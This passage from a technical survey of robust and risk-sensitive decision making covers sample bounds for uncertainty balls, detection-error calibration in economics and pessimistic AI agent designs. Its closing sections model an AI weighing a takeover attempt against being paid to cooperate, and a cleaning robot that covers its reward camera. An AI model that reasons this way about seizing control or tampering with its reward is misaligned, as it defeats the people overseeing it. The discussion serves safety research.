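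Early bounds for KL balls contained the factor exp(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 22,000 at γ = 0.9 and 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. This factor comes from the logarithm in the backup. With rewards between 0 and 1, V can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the average of exp(−V/λ) can be exponentially small. When the average is that small, even a slight error in it can cause a large error in its logarithm.

Later proofs avoid the exponential by comparing each estimated transition probability with the true one. If every estimate is within 10 percent of its true value, so is the average of exp(−V/λ), however large V is. But estimating the rarest transition this accurately takes a number of samples proportional to 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the baseline. The best previous bound was N/[p_min(1 − γ)⁴ε²], where N is the number of state-action pairs.

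Wang and colleagues improve this bound and supply lower bounds for every radius. They assume finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, (s,a)-rectangular balls of equal radius, and the same number of independent samples for every state and action. Let

B = N/[(1 − γ)³ε²],

which is the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, their bounds are:

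| Radius | Sufficient number of samples | Necessary number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| η < 1 − γ | B × [min{exp(2η/p_min), 1 + 2√η/p_min, 2/p_min} + √η/(1 − γ)] | B |
| 1 − γ ≤ η ≤ 1 | The same expression | B × max{1, ηe^η/(1 − γ), η²(1 − γ)/p_min} |
| 1 < η < log(1/p_min) | B × [1/p_min + e^η/(1 − γ)] | The same expression as for 1 − γ ≤ η ≤ 1 |
| η ≥ log(1/p_min) | N/p_min | N/p_min |

The lower bound for the smallest radii comes from earlier work. The new bounds in the two middle rows assume γ > 3/4 and ε < 1/{1000(1 − γ)[η + log(2/(1 − γ))]}. The term with p_min in the denominator also requires p_min ≤ 1/8. With fewer samples than the lower bound, any algorithm has more than a 1 in 8 chance of missing the target on at least one of two problems that Wang and colleagues construct.

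Take γ = 0.9 and p_min = 0.05. At η = 0.0207, the upper bound is 3.7 times B, whereas the previous one was 200 times B. At η = 1, the upper bound is 50 times B and the lower bound is 27 times B. (These multiples leave out the constants and logarithms, so they compare rates rather than actual sample counts.)

Once η reaches log(1/p_min), which is 3.0 in this example, the number of samples required no longer depends on ε. The agent then plans for the worst possible path, ignoring how likely each transition is, so it only has to learn which transitions can happen. About 20 samples per state-action pair, times a logarithmic factor, are enough.

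For intermediate radii, the upper and lower bounds can be far apart. Wang and colleagues state in their introduction that the ratio of the upper bound to the lower is at most of the order of max{1/(1 − γ), (1 − γ)/p_min}, but their tables contain larger gaps. When p_min is well below 1 − γ and η is just below 1 − γ, the ratio is about √(1 − γ)/p_min. With γ = 0.99 and p_min = 10⁻⁶, the ratio is about 100,000, ten times the stated limit.

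Another problem is that a learner's records may not include a rare transition. If 93 recorded steps contain no failure, the estimated chance of failure is zero, and every distribution in an ordinary KL ball around this estimate also gives failure zero probability. Nilim and El Ghaoui also use likelihood regions, which reverse the arguments of the divergence. With a radius of 0.0207, the reversed ball allows a failure probability of up to 0.0204, so the worst-case expected life is 49 steps instead of infinite.

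### χ² and total-variation balls

Learning is easier with some other distances. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. Wang and colleagues report that the best possible rate for total-variation balls is

N/[(1 − γ)²ε²] × min{1/η, 1/(1 − γ)}.

This is never above B, and it falls below B once η exceeds 1 − γ, because nature can move a probability of η to the worst state in any transition. All states then share much of the same risk, which limits the differences in value that the learner has to estimate. For χ² balls, the upper bound is B × [1 + max{η, √η}/(1 − γ)], and the lower bound has η in place of the maximum. Neither distance requires extra samples when p_min is small, whereas KL does.

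But a designer should not choose a distance for its sample requirements alone, because each one protects against different errors. Suppose the radius of each ball is just large enough to lower the machine's survival probability from 0.95 to 0.90. The same radius has very different effects on a more reliable machine:

| Ball | Expected life, baseline survival 0.95 | Expected life, baseline survival 0.9999 |
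|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10,000 |
| χ² | 10 | 418 |
| KL | 10 | 154 |
| Total variation | 10 | 20 |

The total-variation ball adds five percentage points to the chance of failure for either machine, so it treats the reliable one almost as if it were the ordinary one. With the χ² and KL balls, the increase depends on how rare failure is under the baseline. KL's lighter penalty on large increases in the chance of a rare failure also helps explain why learning with KL balls depends on p_min.

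### Constraints on safety

Designers may want a policy that earns a high reward and meets a safety requirement. Ganguly and Ghosh study the problem of maximizing the worst-case expected reward while keeping the worst-case expected total of a second quantity, called utility, at or above a threshold b. They show that the best policy may need memory even when the balls are rectangular.

In an example adapted from theirs, the process first passes through one of two states with equal probability. One gives a reward of 1 and the other a utility of 1. Both lead to a final state, where the agent can choose a reward of 1 or a utility of 1. The required utility is 1. An agent that remembers the first state chooses whichever it did not receive there, and always ends with 1 of each. If nature can change the first probability by up to 0.1, which takes a KL ball of radius 0.02, an agent without memory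 must choose utility at the end with probability 0.6, because its chance of getting utility earlier can fall to 0.4. The worst model for reward shifts the first probability the other way, so the worst expected reward is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The agent loses reward because it has to prepare for two worst cases that cannot both occur.

Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm includes the utility still required in the state and solves a small linear program at each step. For problems with H steps, they give sample bounds of NH⁵/ε² for total variation and (1 + η)NH⁵/ε² for χ², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their KL theorem gives N²H⁴/(η²p_min²ε²), but the text below it has N instead of N². Both versions grow without limit as η approaches zero. The problem then becomes an ordinary constrained one, so this growth probably comes from the proof.

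The algorithm also applies the requirement separately in every state, which is stricter than requiring it on average. Suppose b is 0.5 and the process goes to one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, no utility is available. In the second, the agent can choose a utility of 1 with no reward, or a utility of 0.5 with a reward of 1. The agent must choose the utility of 1 to meet the requirement on average, but the algorithm chooses 0.5 because that is enough within the second state, so the average utility is only 0.25. The claimed guarantee therefore needs a further condition, for example that the agent can meet the remaining requirement from every state it might reach.

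In tests with KL balls, the algorithm learned faster than two earlier methods on a small river-crossing task and reached the same reward. On a larger, randomly generated problem, it met the safety requirement most of the time, and more reliably than the other methods.

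## How much pessimism is reasonable

A planner must choose a radius η for a KL ball or a λ for a penalty, and the theory so far determines neither. In linear control, breakdown puts an upper limit on κ, but this only excludes values at which every policy has infinite cost. Economists and statisticians narrow the choice further by asking which worst-case models the agent's own data could rule out.

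### Detection-error probabilities

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, propose that an agent should guard only against models that it could not easily distinguish from the baseline using its data. They measure this with a hypothetical test. A data set of the available size is drawn from either the baseline or the worst-case model, each with prior probability one half, and an observer picks the model that makes the data more likely. The detection-error probability is the chance that the observer picks the wrong model. It is 50 percent when the models are identical, and falls towards zero as they differ more or the data set grows.

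At β = −2, the worst-case model of the running gamble has a 0.119 chance of winning, against 0.5 under the baseline. If the agent has data from ten plays, two wins or fewer are more likely under the worst-case model, and three or more are more likely under the baseline. The baseline gives two wins or fewer 5.5 percent of the time, and the worst-case model gives three or more 10.7 percent of the time. The detection-error probability is the average of these two error rates, 8.1 percent.

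QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on later work in this line, uses levels of 10 and 20 percent. By that guide, β = −2 is slightly too pessimistic after ten plays. A β of −1.85 would give an error of 10 percent, and −1.1 would give 20 percent. More data leave less room for pessimism:

| Plays | β at a 10 percent error | Worst-case chance of winning | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
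| 10 | −1.85 | 0.136 | 0.296 |
| 100 | −0.51 | 0.375 | 0.437 |
| 1,000 | −0.16 | 0.460 | 0.480 |

An agent that follows the 10 percent rule takes the sure 0.4 after ten plays and the gamble after a hundred.

The rule limits the worst-case model, so the λ it allows depends on the stakes. If the gamble pays 0 or 2, an agent with λ = 0.5 plans for a 0.018 chance of winning, and the error after ten plays drops to 1.2 percent. To keep the error at 8.1 percent, λ has to double when the payoffs double. An agent that adjusts λ this way behaves as if it had a fixed KL ball.

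Anderson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about changes in the economy. When they made consumption growth persistent, the same λ produced a larger, more easily detected distortion. λ should presumably stay the same in both economies if it describes a taste for avoiding risk, but it should change with what can be learned from the data if it describes doubt about a model.

They acknowledge that the test is deliberately simple. It compares only two models, treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and requires a decision after a fixed amount of data. A designer who thinks mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one is worse than the reverse would want to weight the errors differently.

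The test also depends on how much data the agent has, but not on the outcomes. Consider an agent that assumes it is certain to lose the gamble. After two plays, the test can go wrong only if a fair coin loses twice, so the error is 12.5 percent and this extreme pessimism passes the 10 percent rule, even if the agent has just won both plays. Before any plays, the error is 50 percent for every β, so the test sets no limit on pessimism. The people Baillon and colleagues asked about an unknown box had seen no draws from it, so by this test none of them was too pessimistic.

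### Bounds and exact values

Let L be the likelihood of the data under the worst-case model divided by their likelihood under the baseline model. The detection-error probability is half the average of min(L, 1) under the baseline model. This is hard to compute for complicated processes, so Anderson and colleagues use Chernoff's upper bound. For any α between 0 and 1, min(L, 1) is at most L^α, so the detection-error probability is at most half the baseline average of L^α, which is often much easier to calculate.

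The bound can be loose. For ten plays of the gamble at β = −2, the best choice of α gives a bound of 19 percent, more than twice the exact value. A modeller who relied on the bound would wrongly conclude that β = −2 easily satisfies the 10 percent rule.

The exact value is simple if the worst-case model shifts the mean of Gaussian noise by h standard deviations per period. After N periods, it is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −h√N/2, while the bound is ½exp(−Nh²/8). For 200 quarters, Anderson and colleagues report:

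| Shift h per quarter | Chernoff bound | Exact error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 38.9% | 24.0% |
| 0.16 | 26.4% | 12.9% |
| 0.20 | 18.4% | 7.9% |
| 0.30 | 5.3% | 1.7% |

Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* gives a simple way to compute these probabilities exactly for a wider class of consumption models with Gaussian errors. *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems* (2010) uses detection errors to choose risk-sensitivity parameters when the agent cannot observe the state directly.

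The shift h is also roughly how much distrust adds to the market price of risk. Estimates of that price are about 0.25 per quarter, but a shift of 0.25 has a detection error of only 3.9 percent. Anderson and colleagues therefore conclude that plausible doubts could explain a substantial part, but not all, of the premium on risky assets.

They check this in a permanent-income model with habits, where the distortion varies with the state of the economy. In 1,000 simulations, shifts of 0.10 and 0.20 gave errors of 23.1 and 5.4 percent, close to the values in the table. The worst-case distortion falls mostly on the more persistent part of income, because the consumer already smooths out temporary changes. In QuantEcon's simplified version without habits, consumption changes by 41 percent of the initial size of a persistent shock, but by only 2 percent of a temporary one.

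### Risk aversion of 50, or doubt about growth

Thomas Tallarini showed in 2000 that a model with a representative consumer could explain both the high average return on shares and the low return on safe assets. But the consumer's coefficient of relative risk aversion (the Arrow–Pratt measure multiplied by wealth or consumption) had to be about 50. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found risk aversion of 50 or 100 in people's portfolios, their insurance deductibles, the wages of jobs with risky earnings or the revenue of state lotteries.

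Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, reply that the coefficient measures the consumer's doubts about the model of consumption growth. They give the consumer logarithmic utility, which has a coefficient of 1, and multiplier preferences with penalty weight λ. This consumer ranks consumption plans exactly as Tallarini's does if Tallarini's coefficient is

1 + 1/[(1 − γ)λ],

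where γ is the discount factor. The lottery evidence is then no objection, because a person can doubt a growth forecast and still trust the odds of a lottery.

QuantEcon redoes the calculation with γ = 0.995 and 235 quarters of American data from 1948 to 2006. Consumption follows a random walk with mean growth of 0.495 percent a quarter and a standard deviation of 0.5 percent.

| Detection error | Equivalent risk aversion | Worst-case growth per quarter |
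|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.495% |
| 20% | 23 | 0.440% |
| 10% | 34 | 0.411% |
| 5% | 44 | 0.388% |
| 1% | 62 | 0.343% |

A consumer at the 10 percent level therefore worries that annual growth is about 1.65 percent instead of 2 percent. Almost six decades of data do not rule this out, and it would take about 97 years to bring the error down to 5 percent. Monthly data over the same period would not help, because the precision of an estimated growth rate depends on the length of the record, not on how often someone measures growth.

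This doubt explains only part of the premium. In QuantEcon's data, shares earned an average excess return of 0.254 standard deviations per quarter. Logarithmic utility alone allows for only 0.005. At a detection error of 10 percent, the model allows for 0.173, about two thirds of the total. Explaining all of it requires an equivalent risk aversion of 50, at which the detection error is only 3 percent. Barillas and colleagues claim only that plausible doubts "approach" the required level, which is consistent with these figures.

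QuantEcon also argues that, for detection errors between 5 and 20 percent, worst-case growth stays inside or very near a band of two standard errors around the estimate. But by its own formulas, worst-case growth is 1.68 standard errors below the estimate at a detection error of 20 percent, 2.56 at 10 percent and 3.29 at 5 percent. An economist who rejects growth rates more than two standard errors from the estimate would therefore reject the consumer's worst-case growth rate at a detection error of 10 percent.

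Tallarini also considered a model in which consumption returns to a steady trend after each shock. Shocks then matter less for the future, so the equivalent risk aversion at a 10 percent detection error is 168 instead of 34. (QuantEcon puts the value needed to explain share returns in this model at about 75, but its formulas give about 245.) Barillas and colleagues point out that the two models produce almost the same asset prices at the same detection error. QuantEcon treats this as support for the doubt interpretation. But the detection error and the price of model uncertainty both depend only on the shift h and the length of the record, so the agreement follows from the formulas and is not independent evidence that consumers have such doubts.

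Lucas estimated that removing all fluctuations in aggregate consumption would be worth about 0.05 percent of consumption. In the random-walk model, where shocks are permanent, removing known risk is worth 0.25 percent, and removing the consumer's doubt at the 10 percent level is worth another 8 percent. If the consumer's pessimism reflects doubt about the model, Tallarini's large estimates of the benefit of stability would mostly measure the benefit of knowing the right model, which stabilizing the economy would not by itself provide.

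The size of this benefit depends heavily on the model of consumption. Barillas and colleagues report nearly identical costs of doubt for the two models, but QuantEcon's formulas for multiplier preferences give 8 percent for the random walk and only 1.7 percent for the model with a trend.

These consumers do not learn, because they discount the future and decisive data would arrive too late, though Anderson and colleagues name learning as an important extension. If consumers kept the detection error at 10 percent as the record grew, the shift they feared would fall in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the amount of data. Four times as much data would halve the shift and cut the premium due to doubt by about half.

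### Radii that shrink with the sample

Statisticians can also choose η directly, as Iyengar does for transition probabilities. For a gamble with two outcomes, the radius for 95 percent confidence is about 1.92/n nats after n plays. If half the plays were wins, the lowest chance of winning within the ball is 0.20 after ten plays, 0.402 after a hundred and 0.469 after a thousand.

To compare this rule with detection errors, multiply the relative entropy per observation by the number of observations. When the only unknown is the mean of Gaussian noise, the limits are:

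| Rule | Total relative entropy allowed |
|---|---|
| Detection error of 20% | 1.42 nats |
| 95% confidence region | 1.92 nats |
| Detection error of 10% | 3.28 nats |
| Detection error of 5% | 5.41 nats |

The 10 percent rule therefore allows more pessimism than a standard confidence region. The worst-case model of the gamble at β = −2 has a total KL divergence of 3.28 nats after ten plays, so it lies well outside the 95 percent ball.

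A 95 percent ball is supposed to contain the true distribution in about 95 of every 100 samples. Whenever it does, every act's true expected payoff is at least its worst case over the ball. The agent can then compare any number of acts, choose the one with the best worst case, and still rely on that worst case as a lower bound on the act's true expected payoff.

This coverage is only approximate, and the actual coverage can be much lower for rare events. Suppose each play has a 1 percent chance of a loss. About 37 percent of samples of a hundred plays contain no losses. An ordinary KL ball around such a sample excludes the true distribution, as with the machine whose records showed no failures, so the actual coverage is at most about 63 percent.

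Reversing the arguments of the divergence solves this problem when there are only two outcomes. The chance that KL(estimate‖truth) exceeds η is at most 2exp(−nη) for every n, by another of Chernoff's bounds. A radius of log(40)/n, or about 3.69/n, therefore guarantees at least 95 percent coverage. After five wins in ten plays, the ball includes chances of winning as low as 0.139.

Covering a whole distribution requires a much larger radius when there are many outcomes. With a thousand outcomes and 10,000 observations, the 95 percent radius is about 0.054 nats, which lets nature lower an act's expected payoff by up to about a third of a standard deviation. If the agent needs a lower limit on the expected payoff of only one act, chosen in advance, a radius of 1.35/n is enough. Nature can then lower that payoff by about 1.645σ/√n, the margin in an ordinary one-sided 95 percent confidence limit.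 With 10,000 observations, this is about 0.016 standard deviations.

The smaller radius is not enough if the agent compares many acts. With twenty acts and separate data on each, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one lower limit is too high, and an agent that picks the act with the highest limit tends to pick one whose limit is too high.

All these radii protect only against sampling error. They assume that past and future observations are independent draws from one distribution. After a million plays the 95 percent radius is about two millionths of a nat, so the agent trusts its estimate almost completely, even if someone replaced the coin yesterday. A designer who worries about such changes needs to add an allowance that does not shrink as the sample grows, and data from the old coin cannot determine how large that allowance should be.

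### Caution in human movement

Another approach is to measure how cautious people are. Movement tasks are convenient for this because experimenters can set the noise and the costs, and participants can learn both through practice.

In *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010) asked people to steer a virtual ball towards a target while random noise disturbed its path. The cost, in points, combined the ball's final distance from the target with the amount of control used. Participants changed their strategy with the amount of noise, as the risk-averse model predicts, whereas an ordinary LQG controller's strategy would not depend on it.

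In *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration*, Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2012) studied uncertainty about a hidden quantity instead. Participants inferred a target's position by combining noisy visual feedback with prior experience in a roughly Bayesian way. When some responses carried higher penalties than others, participants shifted towards those with lower penalties if they were very uncertain. This fits a model with a negative β applied to the belief.

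Both experiments are evidence against a risk-neutral controller, but neither shows whether participants disliked known risk or distrusted their model, because the same exponential formula describes both. In *Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing, but Not by Motor vs. Non-Motor Context* (2016), Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun varied ambiguity directly by hiding part of the information about each option. The same people tended to avoid ambiguous options when the display showed samples from urns, and to prefer them when it showed partly hidden bars. When the display stayed the same, it made no difference whether they had to hit a target or just make a choice. In the free-energy model, β changes sign when people switch from avoiding ambiguity to preferring it, so a β fitted to one display would predict the wrong choices with the other.

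## AI agents designed to be pessimistic

The designer of an artificial agent can choose its β, whereas experimenters have to estimate a person's. A designer might make β negative, hoping that an agent that plans for a hostile world will avoid actions that could end in disaster. This works only if the agent's baseline gives the disaster some probability, its utility function ranks the disaster low, it computes the worst case well, and the caution itself does no harm. Formal kinds of pessimism that don't use relative entropy depend on similar conditions.

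### A set of world-models and a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent meant to avoid failures its designers cannot list in advance. The agent has a countable class of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history. It starts with a prior over these models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total posterior probability exceeds a chosen threshold *b*. (Cohen and Hutter call this threshold β, but it isn't an inverse temperature.) It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

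Suppose four models have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. A familiar action is worth 0.5 under all of them, while an unfamiliar one is worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 respectively:

| Share *b* | Models in the set | Pessimistic value of the unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.6, 0.3 and 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | All four | 0 |

The agent takes the unfamiliar action at *b* = 0.85 but not at 0.95. An ordinary Bayesian agent values the action at 0.788 and takes it.

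Because pessimism discourages exploration, Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, who can act on the agent's behalf. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the mentor's expected reward under them. The agent lets the mentor act when this exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or when that pessimistic value is zero.

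### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's class of world-models includes the true environment, that its class of mentor-models includes the mentor's policy, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the chance that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They give no limit on how long this takes. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so an early, irreversible mistake would lower the mentor's value too.

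Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a new kind of accident. Let μ_E be a world-model that agrees with the truth until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no data can count against μ_E relative to the truth. If μ_E is in the agent's set, any action that causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another action, or asks the mentor if every action has a value of zero. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most

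(1 − *b*)/w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E. If that is one in a million, *b* must be 0.99999999 to bring the bound down to 1 percent.

To make sure μ_E is in the class, Cohen and Hutter include every world-model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory. The theorem then covers every event that a program can recognize within related limits. The designer doesn't have to define the event or even know that it would be bad.

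The agent also avoids unprecedented events that would be good, such as the first cure for a disease. When a new event is unavoidable, the agent asks the mentor. The positive reward that follows refutes μ_E, which is why the proof needs a minimum reward. But if the mentor causes an accident, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it.

The agent is also impractical to compute. Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm examines every possible history up to a planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, two actions, two possible rewards and an error of 0.01, there are about 10²⁷⁶ histories. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the method is tractable only for very simple classes of models, and hope that approximations will keep its benefits.

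The paper shows that the agent can do better than its mentor in a toy example where the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2. The agent learns to take the larger reward more than half the time, whatever *b* is. For complex tasks, the paper gives only informal arguments that a pessimistic agent would outperform a human mentor.

### How a posterior share differs from a KL ball

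In the example with four models, an agent that applies β = −2 to its belief assigns the unfamiliar action a value of 0.703 and takes it. It still takes into account how improbable the bad models are. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses a model's probability only to decide whether to include the model in its set, so the value it assigns to the action drops from 0.8 to 0.1 as soon as the third model enters the set.

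A KL ball around the true model never contains μ_E, whatever its radius, because μ_E predicts a reward of zero where the true model gives that reward a probability of zero. A ball around the agent's average over all its models does contain μ_E if the radius is large enough. If μ_E has a posterior probability of 1 percent, a radius of log 100, or 4.6 nats, is enough. But for any other event with a probability of 1 percent, including plain bad luck, a ball of that size also contains a model in which the event is certain. The running gamble would then be worth 0. Cohen and Hutter's agent values it at 0.5 if all its models agree that the coin is fair, because the agent is risk-neutral within each model.

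The two sets also respond differently to data. Cohen and Hutter prove that the predictions of all the models in their set converge to the truth for the policy the agent follows, whereas a ball of fixed radius never shrinks. They also criticize robust Markov decision processes for assuming that the transition probabilities are approximately known everywhere, since an agent could learn them only by visiting the failure states it ought to avoid.

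### Infra-Bayesianism

Any real agent is much smaller than the world it acts in, so its models may all be wrong. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this situation. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes it as one where the true distribution need not belong to the agent's class of models, and Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents the theory as a solution to misspecified priors. In the theory's simplest form, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set.

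The set doesn't need a baseline at its centre. Suppose the agent knows that coin A is fair but cannot model the process that determines coin B. Its set contains every joint distribution under which A is fair. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.5 for coin A and 0 for coin B. No KL ball around a baseline of two fair coins gives these values, because a ball large enough to contain a distribution under which B always lands tails also contains one under which A always does.

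The full theory uses infradistributions, which can also add a constant to a distribution's expected utility. Multiplier preferences fit this form, with λ KL(p‖q) as the constant for each model p. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore trust a single baseline q if it has reason to, but doesn't have to.

The agent's worst-case value is guaranteed only if its set contains the truth. This condition is easier to satisfy than Cohen and Hutter's assumption, because the agent can describe the parts of the world it understands and leave the rest unspecified. But if it leaves too much unspecified, it values every uncertain option at that option's worst payoff.

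### Trained agents

Researchers have also trained agents to be cautious without having them solve a worst-case problem. Ordinary temporal-difference learning moves an estimate v towards each observed payoff x by a fraction of the error δ = x − v. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) multiplies each step by 2/[1 + exp(−βδ)]. When β is negative, a payoff below the estimate moves it more than a payoff equally far above it. For Gaussian payoffs, the estimate settles at the mean plus β·variance/2, which is the exact certainty equivalent. For other payoffs, the result is only approximate. In the running gamble at β = −2, the estimate settles at 0.222, while the exact certainty equivalent is 0.283.

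Another approach changes the agent's experience. In memory-based meta-learning, a network trains on many related tasks until it can adapt quickly to a new one. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested such networks on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The networks behaved like Bayes-optimal agents, and the internal computations of the two were similar enough for one kind of agent to approximately simulate the other.

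Bayes-optimal agents are neutral to both risk and ambiguity. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) therefore changes how the network's training experience is generated, and reports that the agents became sensitive to both in basic decision-making experiments. Suppose a trainer shows the network a fair coin that pays 1 for a win, but lets it win only 11.9 percent of the time. The network learns to prefer a sure 0.4 to the gamble. But it values the gamble at 0.119, not the KL-robust 0.283, because its experience includes the adversarial distortion of the odds without the KL penalty.

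### Language models with exponential utility

More recently, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that AI companies train language models to have exponential utility, and so constant absolute risk aversion, over money and other resources. The aim is to be able to pay a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from its developers', not to rebel. Anna Salamon presented the general idea earlier in a talk, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, based mostly on work by Carl Shulman.

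Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the world, and expects to end up with nothing if it fails. It also thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. A risk-neutral AI would cooperate only if offered almost the whole universe, or more than half of it if it fully trusted the promise. With κ = 0.01 per dollar, Forethought's main example, an offer of $394 is enough. The utility of w dollars is 1 − exp(−0.01w), which never exceeds 1, so a 50 percent chance of any amount has an expected utility of at most 0.5, while a 51 percent chance of $394 has slightly more.

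The method fails if the AI thinks takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, because then no payment is large enough. Forethought accepts this, but expects less powerful AIs to come first and suggests paying them to reveal their goals and help make later systems safe.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train this preference into two Qwen and two Gemma models. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid," together with the exponential formula at κ = 0.01. They gave a description to a frozen copy of each model and trained a second copy, without the description, to match the frozen copy's behaviour. The training questions were open-ended, but in the main test the models chose between gambles with stated probabilities.

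Prompting worked on all four models, but training worked much better on Gemma than on Qwen in the standard test. The pattern reversed when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, such as by replacing numerical probabilities with words. The best-performing trained versions of the two Qwen models made 90 and 95 percent of choices as the formula requires, compared with 46 to 57 percent for those trained directly on the standard test's format. On Gemma, the directly trained models did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more inclined toward immediate rewards.

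These tests use hypothetical gambles, whereas the safety argument concerns a real opportunity to take over. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* trains a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on low stakes and tests it on astronomically high ones. Forethought describes the transfer as substantial but imperfect. It acknowledges that no experiment can safely test whether risk aversion carries over to a real takeover opportunity, so the case for that relies on extrapolation.

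### Disasters with too little weight

An agent with a negative β ignores any disaster that its baseline excludes, and it may also largely ignore one that its baseline gives a small positive probability. At κ = 2, the earlier gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of paying 0 instead of 1 is still worth almost 1. At κ = 30 it is worth 0.46, but the running gamble with a fair coin is worth only 0.023. A single κ large enough to guard against very unlikely disasters makes the agent refuse nearly every ordinary risk.

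A designer can apply the negative β only to the agent's belief about which model is right, so that a coin known to be fair keeps its value of 0.5. Cohen and Hutter include models in which unprecedented events are disastrous, and ignore how improbable these models are once they are in the set. In both cases, protection depends on the prior probability of the dangerous model.

### Disasters that the utility function likes

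Caution about probabilities doesn't correct a mistake in the utilities. Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a camera that checks the floor. Cleaning gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while covering the camera always gives 0.8. A risk-neutral robot cleans, but at κ = 2 cleaning is worth only 0.753, so the robot covers the camera. Caution makes its behaviour worse here because covering the camera gives a more reliable reward than cleaning.

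Cohen and Hutter suggest that their agent would avoid this by being pessimistic about the source of its rewards. Past rewards may fit two models equally well, one in which reward depends on what the camera records and one in which it depends on whether the operators are satisfied. If both are in the agent's set of models, the agent values covering the camera at no more than its value under the second model, which is presumably low. The argument, which they call informal, requires the second model to have enough posterior probability, and it doesn't apply to an agent that treats its utility function as known.

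### Worst cases that the planner misses

An agent that can't calculate the exact worst case has to search for it, and the agent's choice of plan makes search failures more harmful because it favors plans whose flaws the search missed. Suppose that a hundred plans each have a hidden, disastrous flaw, and that the search has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each flaw. The agent rejects the plans whose flaws it finds, but prefers any of the remaining ones to a safe but modest alternative. The search will almost certainly miss at least one flaw, and the agent will then choose a disastrous plan. Even if the search has a 99 percent chance of finding each flaw, the agent will choose a disastrous plan 63 percent of the time.

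Relative entropy has an advantage here, because the exponential formula gives the worst case exactly without a search over models. However, the formula requires the baseline probability of every outcome of every plan. If the agent has to estimate these probabilities, the hundred plans cause the same problem, since the agent will favour plans whose chance of disaster it has underestimated.

### Paying for control

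A cautious agent will give up expected value, up to its risk premium, in exchange for certainty. For the running gamble, that premium is 0.217 at κ = 2 and 0.431 at κ = 10. If the uncertainty comes from other people's decisions, the agent may get certainty by taking those decisions away from them. This may also harm others in ways that its utility function leaves out.

At large stakes, the formula can give extreme values. In one of Dhoot and colleagues' test questions, the correct choice for κ = 0.01 per dollar is a gamble with an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14 percent chance of losing $70,000. Its expected gain is $14,280, but the formula values it at −$69,803. An agent that followed the formula exactly would pay about $69,800 to avoid this gamble, even though the test counts it as the correct choice. The formula values the other option, which has a 22 percent chance of the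 same loss, only $45 lower.

One reply is that seizing control is itself a gamble. Suppose the agent gets a sure payoff of 1 if it succeeds, −1 if it fails, and the running gamble if it leaves people in charge. A risk-neutral agent tries to seize control if its chance of success is above 75 percent, while an agent with κ = 2 does so only above 94 percent. Caution therefore deters weak agents, but an agent that is nearly sure to succeed would still try.

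Forethought considers a harder case, in which takeover would also prevent a catastrophe. It imagines an AI that values blue paperclips, dislikes red ones, and can buy one blue paperclip per dollar. There is an independent 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips. A takeover attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, so it halves that risk to 10 percent. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20 percent, but the AI still has a 51 percent chance of receiving $394, which would buy 394 blue paperclips and partly offset a catastrophe. Under exponential utility, a catastrophe offset in this way is only about 2 percent as bad as the full one. Cooperation is therefore as bad as a 9.998 percent chance of the full catastrophe, slightly better than the 10 percent chance from attempting takeover.

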